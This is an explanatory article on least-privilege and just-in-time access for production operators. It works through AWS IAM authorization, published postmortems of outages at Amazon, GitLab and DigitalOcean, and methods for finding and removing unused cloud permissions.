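# Least-Privilege and Just-in-Time Access for Production Operators

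## Who can change production, and what a privilege is

Least privilege is the computer security principle that each person or program should hold only the permissions its current work requires. Just-in-time access also limits how long permissions last, granting a powerful permission when a task calls for it and removing it automatically soon afterwards. Both ideas matter most in *production*, the live systems and data that customers depend on, as opposed to the test or staging copies where engineers try things out. An *operator* is any person or program that changes or repairs production, including scripts that run every night and, more recently, AI agents.

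This example uses an invented firm that keeps its live systems in one account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The account holds 25 databases, and forty engineers are its permanent administrators. Together they make 120 manual interventions a month, such as correcting a customer's record or deleting unused resources.

### One command, from terminal to database

One of the 40 wants to delete a database called `orders-old`, which has sat idle since a migration last year. She types the AWS command `aws rds delete-db-instance`, followed by the database's name and two options. One option skips the final snapshot, a last full copy of the data, and the other deletes the automated backups. She doesn't want to pay for copies of a useless database. But she has pasted the wrong name, `orders`, which is the live database.

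Her terminal sends the command to AWS as a request and signs it with a *credential*, a password, key, token or certificate that lets an operator use its permissions. Hers is an access key, a pair of character strings stored in a file on her laptop. AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM) then does two separate jobs, which AWS's *How IAM works* describes in order.

The first job is *authentication*, which establishes who is making the request. IAM matches the key to an identity that the account trusts, in this case her user account. A *principal* is any such identity, whether it belongs to a person or an application. A *role* is an identity that several people or programs can take on when they need its permissions.

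*Authorization* determines what that identity may do. For each request, IAM identifies the action (delete a database), the resource (`orders`), the principal, and circumstances such as the time, the network address and any labels on the database. It checks these against the applicable *policies*, which are documents that list which actions to allow or deny on which resources. IAM denies a request unless a policy allows it, and an explicit deny in any policy overrides every allow. If the firm has also set maximum permissions for the whole organisation or for one identity, those must allow the request too.

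The example firm has attached the same ready-made policy, AdministratorAccess, to all 40 engineers. AWS describes this policy as granting all actions on all resources in the account. AWS therefore allows the request and starts to delete the live database.

According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, deletion removes all the data. The options she chose also skip the final snapshot and delete the automated backups in the same region, but any copies made manually beforehand survive. AWS tells customers to contact its support team immediately, because recovery might be possible for up to six days. A final snapshot would have preserved the data but not the service, since nobody can cancel the deletion once it begins, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*.

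AWS refuses to delete a database that has deletion protection switched on, which is the default for databases created through its web console. Suppose a script created the `orders` database without it. The console would still make the user type "delete me" before deleting it, but the phrase is the same for every database, so it doesn't confirm that the user picked the right one. Deletion protection guards well against mistakes but poorly against deliberate harm, because anyone who is allowed to modify the database can turn it off without interrupting service.

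Authentication worked correctly in this story, since the engineer was who she claimed to be. If a thief had copied the key from her laptop, IAM would still have matched it to her identity, unless the firm also required a second factor such as a code from her phone. Only authorization depends on which database the command names, and the firm's policy allowed the command whichever database it named.

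Engineers can also change production without going through IAM. A database has its own user accounts, and an engineer who logs in to it directly can empty a table without any IAM check on that statement. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Google engineers, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues therefore recommend applying least privilege at every layer where a system authenticates or authorizes anyone.

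### The principle as Saltzer and Schroeder stated it

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer had published five principles the year before, based on his experience with Multics, an early computer system that many users shared. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

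Their main reason was that the principle limits the damage an accident or error can do. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when a question comes up about the misuse of a privilege. In the example firm, any of 40 people, or any script running with one of their keys, could have deleted `orders`. If only three people had held the right to delete it, the investigation would start with those three.

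Two of the other seven principles bear on the example. "Fail-safe defaults" means that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, as IAM does. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a rule that grants permission will probably cause a refusal, and the person refused will complain. An error in a rule that excludes people tends to let somebody in, which nobody notices in normal use. The firm has given up this advantage by granting everything, so any limit it adds now has to be an exclusion.

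"Psychological acceptability" means that a protection mechanism must be easy enough for people to use routinely and correctly. This limits how tight an access policy should be, because engineers will bypass one that stops them from doing their work. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their eight principles served best as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a careful second look.

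The 1975 paper puts accidents first, while current writing gives at least equal weight to theft. Microsoft's documentation for Privileged Identity Management, its service for controlling administrator access, gives two reasons to keep the number of people with powerful access small: a malicious actor might get that access, and an authorized user might inadvertently affect something sensitive. Barrett and colleagues discuss the same two risks, citing phishing emails and mistyped commands, and ask engineers to imagine the worst thing they could do on purpose and the worst mistake they could make.

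*What is just-in-time access?*, an IBM explainer (Badman and Kosinski, 2026), reports that 32% of the incidents IBM's X-Force security team responded to in the previous year involved the abuse of valid accounts. It also reports that breaches that began with stolen or compromised credentials took roughly 246 days to contain. IBM sells products in this field, and the incidents its team handles are not a random sample of break-ins. Even if the true figures were half as large, a thief with an administrator's credentials would have months to use them.

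### Narrowing by action, by resource and by time

A *privilege*, or permission, is the right to perform a given action on a given resource. Its *scope* is the set of actions and resources it covers. A firm can limit the actions a privilege allows, the resources it covers, and the hours in which it exists.

A privilege can be narrowed by action, so that it allows some operations and not others. AWS's *Permission policies to create, modify and, delete resources in Amazon RDS* includes a sample policy for RDS, AWS's database service, that allows every operation whose name begins with "Describe". The holder can look up the settings of any database but change nothing. Read-only access can still be harmful, however. AWS's general ReadOnlyAccess policy also lets the holder read the data in several storage services, which is enough for a thief who wants customer records.

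Narrowing a privilege by resource means naming the things its holder may act on. One AWS sample policy allows changes only to databases labeled "development" or "test", and another forbids deleting one particular database.

Narrowing a privilege by time means setting when it starts and ends. An example from AWS allows an action only between 1 April and 30 June 2020. The idea is old. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a user who wants a file to be accessible only on weekdays between nine and four. Badman and Kosinski think people forget this half of least privilege, because most discussions are about how much a user can reach, not for how long.

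The three cuts protect against different things, as the engineer's command shows. Suppose she makes her mistake at 14:20 and a thief tries her key at 03:00.

| What her permission covers | She types `orders` by mistake | A thief uses her key at night |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, every database, at all hours | The live database goes | The thief can do anything in the account |
| Deletion only, every database, at all hours | The live database goes | The thief can delete databases but not read them |
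| Every action, `orders-old` only, at all hours | IAM refuses | The thief gets one disused database |
| Every action, every database, 14:00 to 15:00 | The live database goes | IAM refuses |
| Deletion only, `orders-old` only, 14:00 to 15:00 | IAM refuses | IAM refuses |

A time limit alone doesn't prevent the slip, because people make slips while they work, within the permitted hour. The resource limit protects `orders`. The time limit is the most effective protection against the thief, at least one who arrives outside the hour. The *blast radius* of a mistake or stolen credential is the amount of harm it can do. Under the last policy in the table, the most anyone can do with her key is delete a database she already planned to delete.

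Firms hand out AdministratorAccess largely because narrow policies take work. AWS says that its ready-made policies do not grant least privilege, that writing policies that do takes time and expertise, and that a firm needs a process for teams to request more permissions. Barrett and colleagues accept the extra work and advise against protecting everything to the same degree. In their example, a company sorts its data into public, sensitive and highly sensitive. Anyone in the company may read the public data, but nobody has permanent access to the highly sensitive data.

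If the firm keeps AdministratorAccess and adds a rule that denies the deletion of `orders`, an administrator can remove the rule and then delete the database, because AdministratorAccess includes the right to change permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the general problem with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara can reach a file, one must check whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. A denial restricts an administrator only if it is set somewhere the administrator can't edit, such as in a policy that another team controls for the whole organisation.

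### Standing, eligible and active access

An engineer has a *standing* privilege if she can delete `orders` at any time, whether or not she has a reason to. Badman and Kosinski give the example of an administrator who needs a database a few times a month but can reconfigure it at any time.

The alternative is to make her *eligible*, which means she can request the privilege but does not hold it now. If the system grants her request, her access becomes *active* for a fixed period. In Microsoft's service, an eligible user may have to pass a second authentication check, give a reason or wait for an approver to activate a role, which then lapses after a preset time. While the role is active, she has the same powers as a permanent holder. Microsoft also uses "active" for an assignment that needs no activation step, and its documentation calls standing access "permanent active". Eligibility can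 have an end date too.

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that a person must follow before getting access. The rule is meant to discourage abuse by making room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. They also saw a problem that applies to every temporary grant. If the right ends while someone is using it, letting them finish may be unsafe, and cutting them off immediately may cause serious disruption.

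*Privileged access management* is the set of tools and procedures that control, issue and record powerful access. Most such systems contain a *vault*, a locked store for the passwords and keys of powerful accounts. A *broker* between the operator and production checks the request, then opens the connection or hands over the credential for a limited time. Badman and Kosinski describe an arrangement in which several people share one administrator account, none of them holds its password permanently, and the vault usually changes the password as soon as a session ends.

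Many systems also record sessions, but sources disagree about how well those recordings can be reviewed. Badman and Kosinski say that a recorded session is fully reviewable afterwards. Barrett and colleagues at Google are much more doubtful about sessions in which somebody types freely at a command line, because a knowledgeable insider can easily evade a log of typed commands, and a reviewer may need to replay even a complete transcript on screen to understand it. Their argument is stronger because they explain how recordings fail. A record such as "deleted database `orders-old`" is easy to review, but it comes from a tool that does one thing, not from a recording of somebody's terminal.

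AI agents, meaning language models that choose and carry out actions through tools and credentials, are a new kind of operator. An agent's command to delete a database passes through the same authentication and authorization as an engineer's, and Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, "every program and every user", already covers it. A firm can work out which permissions a script needs by reading it, because its author fixed the steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs. Badman and Kosinski observe that firms often set agents up quickly with broad permissions, and that agents can take on new tasks, and even pass access to other agents, faster than anyone can keep track. Firms were already in the habit of giving automated accounts more permissions than they needed, so that nothing would break.

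### Counting the example firm's exposure

The amount of standing access in a firm can be put as a number. *Privilege-hours* are the number of holders of a privilege multiplied by the hours each of them holds it. A year has 8,760 hours, so an average month has 730. The example firm's exposure is therefore

40 engineers × 730 hours = 29,200 privilege-hours a month.

The engineers make 120 interventions a month, or three each. If each intervention takes an hour, they use their administrator rights for 120 hours, about 0.4% of the time they hold them. If each takes four hours, the share is 1.6%.

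The figure of 29,200 privilege-hours applies to one stated privilege, here administrator access to the account, and doesn't measure how much that privilege covers. If the firm limited each engineer to five of the 25 databases, every engineer would still be an administrator of some database around the clock, and a count that didn't distinguish between databases would still give 29,200. Counted separately, `orders` would have eight administrators instead of 40, and its exposure would fall from 29,200 privilege-hours to 5,840.

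The risk also varies from hour to hour. An engineer can't paste the wrong name into a terminal while she is asleep, but a thief can still use her key. The risk during the 29,080 idle hours is therefore mostly theft, while the deletion of `orders` happened during one of the other 120 hours.

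## Outages in which an operator's access let a mistake spread

The engineer who deleted `orders` is invented, but Amazon, GitLab and DigitalOcean have published accounts of similar real mistakes. The accounts cover four outages, two of them at Amazon, in which an operator with legitimate access to production did routine work on the wrong target. Each company knows the most about its own outages, but it also chooses what to disclose.

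### Amazon's load balancers, 24 December 2012

A load balancer spreads incoming traffic over a customer's servers. Amazon runs load balancers as a service, using management software called the *control plane* to create them and resize them as traffic changes. The control plane relies on stored records about each load balancer, such as which servers it sends traffic to. At 12:24 pm Pacific time on Christmas Eve 2012, a developer ran a maintenance process that deleted some of these records. According to AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012), the developer had accidentally run it against the production data and didn't notice.

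Load balancers that were already running didn't need the records to pass traffic, so at first customers saw only errors from the control plane. These puzzled Amazon's engineers, because customers could create and manage new load balancers but couldn't manage existing ones. The damage then spread whenever the control plane resized or changed a running load balancer, because without the missing records it configured the load balancer wrongly. Engineers found the cause by examining the malfunctioning load balancers. At 5:02 pm, more than four and a half hours after the deletion, they switched off automatic resizing and several other workflows to stop the spread.

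At the peak, 6.8% of running load balancers had the fault, and customers couldn't resize or modify the rest. Engadget's *Netflix clues viewers in on Christmas Eve service outage* (2012) reports that only "a handful" of Netflix's hundreds of load balancers failed, but the failures affected many TV-connected devices in the US, Canada and Latin America. The first attempt to restore the records took several hours and produced nothing usable. Amazon announced that the service was back to normal at 12:05 pm on Christmas Day, 23 hours and 41 minutes after the deletion.

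AWS normally blocks all access to production data. The load balancer team had made an exception for a very small number of developers, who ran some procedures by hand while the team was still automating them. Each use should have needed its own approval, but somebody had set the access to be persistent, giving the developers a standing privilege. AWS restored the approval requirement, which it says would have prevented the deletion. It also revised its recovery process and planned to reprogram the control plane to recover from lost records without manual repair.

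AWS doesn't explain why approval would have worked, but its wording suggests the reason is that the developer didn't mean to touch production. Someone who thinks they are working on a test copy has no reason to request production access, so the process would have failed for lack of permission, without an approver having to spot the mistake. The claim would be weaker if the developer had also had an approved production task open that afternoon.

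### Amazon S3, 28 February 2017

S3 is Amazon's storage service, and many websites and many of Amazon's other services depend on it. Its engineers were investigating a slow billing system. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), at 9:37 am Pacific time an authorized team member, following an established written procedure, ran a command to remove a small number of servers from a subsystem that the billing process used. One of the command's inputs was wrong, and it removed more servers than intended.

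The extra servers supported two other subsystems. One was the index, which records where every object in the region is and which S3 needs to read, write, list or delete anything. The other allocates space for new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, which Amazon hadn't done in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously since then, and the restart and its safety checks took longer than Amazon expected. S3 began serving reads again at 12:26 pm and was operating normally by 1:54 pm, 4 hours and 17 minutes after the command.

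During that time customers couldn't start new virtual machines in the region, and other Amazon services that keep data in S3 also failed. King (2017), in *Here’s Why Amazon’s Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*, lists Slack and Trello among the affected products. Amazon's status page also depended on S3, so for two hours staff couldn't update the status of individual services there.

Amazon changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum. It also began auditing its other operational tools for similar checks and brought forward work to split the index into smaller parts that restart faster. Amazon lists no change to who may run the command, which makes sense because it describes removing servers as a key operational practice, and the team would still have needed to do it.

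### GitLab, 31 January 2017

In early 2017, GitLab.com, which hosts software projects, ran on a single *primary* database server, with one *secondary* that continuously copied the primary's changes. One evening the database came under heavy load, partly from spam and partly from a background job that was deleting the data of a GitLab employee whose account a troll had reported for abuse. The secondary fell so far behind that copying stopped. To repair it, engineers had to empty its data directory and copy the whole database across again.

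The copying program hung without any useful message. It was waiting for the primary to start sending, which is normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's official documentation made this clear. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer suspected that leftover files were in the way and wiped the directory at around 23:30 UTC, but he ran the command on the primary. He stopped it after a second or two, but only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained, as GitLab (2017) reported the next day. The two servers' names, db1.cluster.gitlab.com and db2.cluster.gitlab.com, differ by one digit, and earlier that night the engineer had said he was about to stop work because it was getting late.

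GitLab couldn't switch to the secondary because its engineers had just emptied it. There were no daily backups, because the backup program was the wrong version for the database and failed every time, and the mail server rejected its warning emails. Nobody had switched on disk snapshots for the database servers. The best remaining copy was one the same engineer had taken by hand about six hours earlier for an unrelated experiment. Copying it back from slow test disks took around 18 hours, and the site was down for about as long. GitLab lost database changes made after 17:20 UTC, which by its estimate affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Code repositories were on separate storage and survived.

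Most of the changes GitLab promised concerned recovery: hourly snapshots, monitoring of backups, automated tests that restore them, and a named owner for data safety. One addressed the mistake itself by making engineers' command prompts show more clearly which server they were on. GitLab's *Listing all issues related to Jan 31st outage to track their progress* marks that change as done and also records a move to continuous backup.

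The company chose not to stop engineers from running particular commands, arguing that a safer delete command would protect only against that one accident, not against disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data. This is a good reason to keep working backups but a weaker reason not to narrow access, since a firm can do both.

GitLab later narrowed access by adopting Teleport, a product that grants temporary connections, to reduce the number of people with continuous production access. According to GitLab's *Getting Access to Teleport*, staff must explicitly request production access, which lasts 12 hours. Site reliability engineers, who keep the live service running and are the people most likely to be repairing a database at midnight, are partly exempt. In GitLab's design for these roles, they hold database and command-line access, while other engineers must request it. GitLab's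 *Accessing the Rails Console as an SRE* also lets them open a console on the live application without approval.

### DigitalOcean, 5 April 2017

An automated testing process deleted the primary database of DigitalOcean, a company that rents out virtual servers. An engineer had configured the process with production credentials by mistake, according to DigitalOcean's *Update on the April 5th, 2017 Outage* (2017). Monitoring raised alerts at 10:24 am Eastern time on April 5, and within three minutes engineers found that the database was gone.

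The company doesn't describe how a test came to delete a database, but an outage at GitHub, another host of software projects, shows one way it can happen. GitHub's test suite destroyed and re-created its database before every run, to get a clean starting point. GitHub's *Today’s Outage* describes how a configuration error pointed the suite at production, where it destroyed and re-created the live database. A program like this does the damage while working correctly, so only the address and the credential in its settings protect the live data.

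Customers' servers kept running during the DigitalOcean outage, but nobody could create or manage one for 4 hours and 56 minutes. The company lost no data because it kept a second copy of the database, called a replica, that deliberately ran behind the original and hadn't yet repeated the deletion. Copying the data back took most of the outage.

DigitalOcean promised to reduce access to the primary database "drastically" for certain actions, which would limit what a misplaced credential could do from any machine. It also promised faster networking and hardware. GitHub planned to make production unreachable from the machine that runs the tests, which would work whatever credential the tests carried. A firm with both access limits would lose its database this way only if two errors occurred.

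### The outages against four controls

A company could have put any of four controls in front of these operators:

- **Approval for each access.** The operator must get a grant before touching production.
- **A narrower role.** The operator's privilege covers fewer actions or fewer resources.
- **A limit built into the tool.** The command itself refuses or slows down an input that would do too much harm.
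- **A pipeline.** Automation checks a reviewed change and applies it, so nobody types it into production.

The table gives the likely result of each. Amazon confirms two of the entries, and the rest are inferences from what the companies published.

| Outage | Approval for each access | Narrower role | Limit in the tool | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon load balancers, 2012 | Prevents it, according to AWS | Unclear: the developers' procedures may have needed to delete records | Probably prevents it, by checking which environment it is in | Probably prevents it: no developer starts the process by hand |
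| Amazon S3, 2017 | Doesn't help: the operator would have held the grant | Probably helps, if the role covers only the servers behind billing | Prevents it, according to AWS | May help, if a reviewer notices the wrong input |
| GitLab, 2017 | Doesn't help: the engineer was already at work on both servers | Probably doesn't help: the repair needed wide powers on both servers | Prevents it, while the tool works | Helps only if automation can do the whole repair |
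| DigitalOcean, 2017 | Depends on whose credentials the test held | Prevents it, if the credentials can't delete a database | Probably prevents it, if the test refuses to run against production | Doesn't help: the operator was already an automated process |

Approval would clearly have helped in only one of the four outages. In the S3 case, an approver would have seen a qualified operator making a sensible request to remove a few servers from a subsystem used by the slow billing system. The operator would still have had access at 9:37 am, and the wrong input would have gone through. An approver who had to confirm the exact command might have caught the mistake, but only by noticing what the operator had missed.

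Approving access to each server separately would probably not have prevented GitLab's outage. A grant for the secondary would not have worked on the primary, but GitLab's first account shows that the same engineer had changed two settings on the primary and restarted its database earlier that night, as part of the same repair. A grant for that work would probably still have been open when he deleted the directory. It could in principle have excluded deletion, but he was using a command line with enough power to reconfigure and restart the database, and it is difficult to give someone that power without also letting them damage the database's files.

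Whether requiring approval would have stopped the test process at DigitalOcean depends on whose credentials it used. If they belonged to an engineer, a rule that issues production credentials only on request would have left the process with nothing to use. If they belonged to the live application, the rule wouldn't have applied, because an application connects to its database all day and nobody can approve each connection. Narrowing the credentials' permissions would work in either case, because few programs need to delete the whole database they depend on.

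Building the limit into the tool works best, and such limits are usually simple. Schulman and Perot (2018) describe a service that checks changes against rules, such as one that lets at most 5% of a data center's content-delivery machines reboot at once. Amazon's minimum capacity for S3 is a rule of this kind. A suitable tool now exists for GitLab's repair. Patroni, which manages groups of servers running PostgreSQL, GitLab's database software, has an operation that deletes a server's data directory and copies the database again. It works "only on replicas", so it would have blocked the engineer's mistake.

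GitLab's *Troubleshooting PostgreSQL replication and failover for Linux package installations*, written for customers who run GitLab on their own servers, recommends a command that uses Patroni for this job. If problems remain, the next step on the page is to delete the directory by hand, with a warning to make sure that the server isn't the leader, Patroni's name for the primary. The limit therefore no longer applies once the normal repair has failed, which is the situation the GitLab engineer thought he was in.

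That column also reflects some hindsight, because it is easy to think of the check that would have caught an outage after it has happened. Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps* criticizes the habit of asking how many past incidents a technique would have prevented, because reliability work only improves the odds. The objection applies most to tool limits, each of which guards against a failure that somebody foresaw. It applies less to a role that can't delete databases, which blocks every command that would delete one, including commands nobody has thought of.

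These four outages can't show how often each control works. AWS publishes reports only on events with broad and significant effects, so the reports would never include a mistake stopped by a refused request. All four outages were also accidents, and requiring approval for each access helps more against an attacker with a stolen key than against an accident.

### Google's estimate of 13%

Google has tried to measure this over many more outages. *Zero Touch Prod*, a conference talk by Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), describes a program that requires every production change to be made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made by an engineer through an audited emergency route. They estimated that the program could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of outages.

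According to their slides, Google set criteria for which outages were in scope, analyzed a "statistically relevant" set of its internal outage reports, and extrapolated the result to all of them. The slides don't include the criteria, sample size or counts, so nobody outside Google can check the figure. Google repeats the figure in a book chapter without describing the method.

It is unclear what the 13% is a share of. The slides give it as a share of "all outages in scope", and the book as a share of all "Google-evaluated outages". If only half of Google's outages were in scope, the figure would be 6.5% of the total. The 13% also combines outages that would have been prevented with outages that would only have been smaller, and Google doesn't separate them. Czapiński and Wolafka write that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the program, but give no numbers.

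The estimate is still useful as a rough upper bound on how much a firm should expect access controls to reduce outages. The people who made it were promoting the program and had little reason to aim low. It covers automation, software checks and emergency access together, so approval alone would presumably prevent fewer outages. Even if the estimate is correct, about seven in eight outages would be unaffected. It also excludes any data thefts that the program stops.

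Czapiński and Wolafka also calculate how the risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. In a team of 14, the chance of at least one such outage is 1 − 0.999^14, or about 1.4%. A company with 100 services, each with its own team of 14, has 1,400 engineers, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.999^1,400, or about 75%. For the 40 administrators in the example firm, the chance is 3.9%.

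This calculation ties the risk to the number of administrators, but in the four outages the mistakes came from the work being done. Only a very small number of developers could reach Amazon's load balancer records, and one of them still deleted some by mistake. Suppose instead that each manual intervention carries the 0.1% risk. The example firm makes 120 a month, or 1,440 a year, so its chance of at least one major outage in a year is 1 − 0.999^1,440, or about 76%. If the firm cut its administrators from 40 to ten and the ten did all the same work by hand, the chance would still be 76%, although a thief would have 30 fewer administrators' credentials to steal.

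## Listing existing access and removing what is not used

Anyone who steals an engineer's credentials gets all her permissions, including those she has never used. A firm can remove the unused permissions without changing how she works, if it can identify them.

### How much access goes unused

According to Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), identities (the accounts of people and programs) use only 1% of the permissions they hold. Microsoft drew on more than 500 risk assessments covering AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. Over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days, and more than half had access to everything. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites the 1% figure from a Microsoft blog post (2023) that repeated it.

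Two other Microsoft reports in the series give similar figures. The *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. The *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* found that 2% of permissions were used in 2023.

Microsoft's 2024 figures come from customers of Entra Permissions Management, a product it was selling to find unused permissions. Microsoft has since dropped the product, announcing that support would end on 1 November 2025 (Dadzie, 2025, *11 days remaining*).

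The percentage also depends heavily on how many permissions each identity holds. Microsoft counted over 40,000 different permissions across the three clouds, so an identity that held all of them would have to use 400 to reach 1%. If half of all identities can do everything, the average will almost inevitably be tiny, however busy they are. The 1% is therefore better evidence that firms grant unlimited access than that their staff and programs are idle.

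*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 open-source applications written for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small pieces of code on demand. The study used software to work out which permissions each application needed from the AWS calls in its source code, then compared them with the permissions its developers had granted. The average application held 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55, or about 0.4%.

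Just over half of the applications had no excess, so that average doesn't describe the typical one. The excess was concentrated where developers had used a *wildcard*, an asterisk that stands for every action or resource. For example, `s3:*` grants all 106 actions in Amazon's storage service. The applications were public projects on GitHub, so the result may not hold for companies' private systems.

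An engineer may also use a permission for one hour a week but hold it for the other 167. CyberArk (2026), which sells privileged access management, reports that 91% of organisations keep at least half of their privileged access always on. Only 1% said they had fully implemented "a modern Just-in-Time (JIT) privileged access model". Censuswide surveyed 500 US practitioners for CyberArk in November 2025, so the 1% is about five people, and it depends on what each took "modern" and "fully" to mean. The 91% is more useful, although it is also self-reported rather than measured.

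### Why excess access stays

Excess permissions cause their holders no trouble. Parkinson and colleagues say these permissions persist because people never use most of them, and they cite the same pattern in automated build workflows on GitHub. But an administrator who removes a permission that a colleague needs will hear about it quickly, possibly during an outage.

Administrators often grant access without knowing what the person needs. In an illustrative example from Google Cloud, an administrator gives a colleague the Project Editor role, with more than 2,000 permissions, because she doesn't understand the colleague's work.

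Narrower roles also mean more policies. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe a task-management application whose five functions share one policy with six permissions. Each function needs only one of the six, so limiting each to what it needs takes five policies instead of one. Across their sample, applications with a policy for each function had 3.6 times the permissions they needed, while those with one policy for everything had 96 times. The narrower design clearly reduces excess permissions, but the sample contained 1,293 functions, and someone would have to write and maintain a policy for each.

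Firms are tempted to use cloud providers' ready-made roles because the providers maintain them. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* explains that Google regularly updates its predefined roles, while customers must maintain any custom roles they create. Google's recommendation tool also stops proposing new custom roles once an organisation has 100 of them or a project has 25. However, providers can add permissions to ready-made roles without the customer doing anything. Yeboah-Duako and Datta report that in December 2021 AWS accidentally added permission to read stored files to a support-service policy meant to allow access only to metadata.

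Accounts for programs are the hardest to clean up. Microsoft points out that an employee has start and end dates in company records, while a program's account can fall out of use without any such record. Developers also embed these accounts in code, so removing one may break something unexpected. Microsoft reports that the inactive share of these accounts fell from 80% in 2022 to 40% in 2023, and credits its own product. Customers of a clean-up product are the firms most likely to be cleaning up, so the drop is weak evidence about other firms.

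Cleaning up access also competes with other work. In CyberArk's survey, 66% of respondents said that traditional reviews of privileged access delay projects, and 63% admitted that employees bypass controls to move faster.

### From a list of identities to a smaller role

A firm can remove excess access in six steps:

1. List every identity, human and machine.
2. Work out what each identity can actually do, including through groups, inherited roles and other roles it can take on.
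3. Compare that with what it has done, according to the logs.
4. Draft a smaller role.
5. Test the draft.
6. Remove the rest.

The people with access are usually easy to list, but the programs are harder. Microsoft's 2024 report gives ten machine identities for every human one, and 50 in small and medium-sized businesses, though its totals of 174.3 million machine and 34.5 million human identities work out at five to one. By these ratios, the example firm's 40 engineers would have between 200 and 2,000 machine identities. The access list must also include accounts outside IAM, such as direct database logins. It goes out of date quickly, since 54% of the organisations in CyberArk's survey find unmanaged privileged accounts or secrets every week.

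The second step produces each identity's *effective permissions*, which are everything it can do by any route. Parkinson and colleagues define the equivalent for an AI agent as the operations it can cause on each resource, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. To compute effective permissions, the firm starts with the identity's own policies and those of its groups. It adds the permissions of every role the identity may take on, then of every role those roles may take on, until it finds no new roles. It then subtracts whatever an explicit denial or an overall limit blocks.

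Suppose the example firm has moved its 40 engineers from AdministratorAccess to a shared role called `operations`, which permits all 1,200 actions in the services the firm uses. A nightly clean-up script has its own policy, which lists a few harmless actions, but somebody also gave it the right to take on the `operations` role, so it can perform all 1,200. Anyone who read only the script's own policy would think it was safe. The firm should likewise count an identity that can edit its own permissions as a full administrator, whatever else its policy contains.

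Google Cloud's tool looks for some of these chains by flagging service accounts that can impersonate accounts in a project other than their own. If a service account is using its right to impersonate, the tool doesn't suggest removing that right, because it can't determine whether removal is safe. The firm has to decide whether the program should work that way.

For the third step, a firm can also read a script's source code, as Yeboah-Duako and Datta did. The code shows calls that never ran during the logged period, such as those the script makes after a rare error. For engineers, the firm must rely on logs and on asking them. A permission that counts as used may still be unnecessary. When a program checks whether it holds certain permissions, Google Cloud counts the check as a use of all of them, so a weekly check would make them all look necessary.

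Barrett and colleagues describe how to test whether a role has enough privilege and no more. The firm writes down what a person in the job must be able to do, then lists actions to attempt, such as reading, bulk reading, writing, deleting and administering, with the result it expects for each. It runs them and compares the actual results with the expected ones. Some attempts should fail. The `operations` role, for example, should be able to restart a test database but not delete `orders`. Barrett and colleagues recommend running these tests before the change takes effect, and monitoring access where the tests are incomplete.

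For the last step, the firm can either replace the old policy or add a second one that restricts it. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) takes the second approach, generating a new policy and combining it with the existing ones so that an action needs permission from both. It leaves the existing policies unchanged to avoid introducing errors. An added restriction is also easy to undo, because deleting it restores the old access at once. The drawback is that the broad policy remains in place and takes full effect again if somebody removes the restriction.

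### How AWS drafts a policy from its logs

AWS can automate much of the third and fourth steps. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, an administrator selects a role, a period of up to 90 days, and the account's CloudTrail logs, which record requests made in the account. The tool identifies the services and actions the role used and drafts a policy, which the administrator can review for seven days.

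The draft is incomplete by design. It lists individual actions for some services, but for others it shows only that the role used the service, and the administrator must add the actions. Where AWS allows a policy to name individual resources, the draft contains a placeholder for the administrator to fill in. The engineer who deleted the wrong database had a real reason to use the delete action, so a draft based on her activity would include it. The policy would prevent her mistake only if the administrator filled in `orders-old` and not every database in the account.

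The draft leaves out some permissions. The tool doesn't identify individual actions on data, such as reading a file in Amazon's storage service. It also omits `iam:PassRole`, the right to hand a role to an AWS service, because CloudTrail doesn't track it. Yeboah-Duako and Datta list `iam:PassRole` among the actions an attacker can use to gain broader permissions. The administrator therefore has no usage data from the tool when deciding whether to grant one of the more dangerous permissions in AWS.

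The draft may also include permissions that it shouldn't. The tool reviews refused requests as well as successful ones, so the draft could include an action that IAM was right to deny. It could also include actions that an engineer took by mistake or that a thief took with her key. The log shows only what somebody did with a role, so a person still has to judge whether the job requires it.

AWS's Access Analyzer can automatically check a policy against a firm's own security standards, which could catch some such errors. The administrator must then attach the new policy and detach the old one. If she leaves both in place, nothing changes, because IAM allows a request that either policy allows.

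### The observation window

AWS's and Google Cloud's tools consider at most 90 days. Suppose the example firm practises recovering from a disaster on one day a year. If an administrator drafts the policy on a random day, the chance that the previous 90 days include the exercise is 90/365, or about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, the draft leaves out the recovery permissions, and the firm may not find out until it has a disaster.

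Shorter windows make this worse, but AWS recommends the shortest possible period so that the tool finishes sooner. AWS also limits each draft to 25 GB of logs and 100,000 log files (*IAM Access Analyzer quotas*), so a busy account may not be able to cover the full 90 days. Google Cloud customers can reduce the wait for recommendations on a project from 90 days to 60 or 30 (*Configure role recommendation generation*), but Google warns that this may make the recommendations less accurate.

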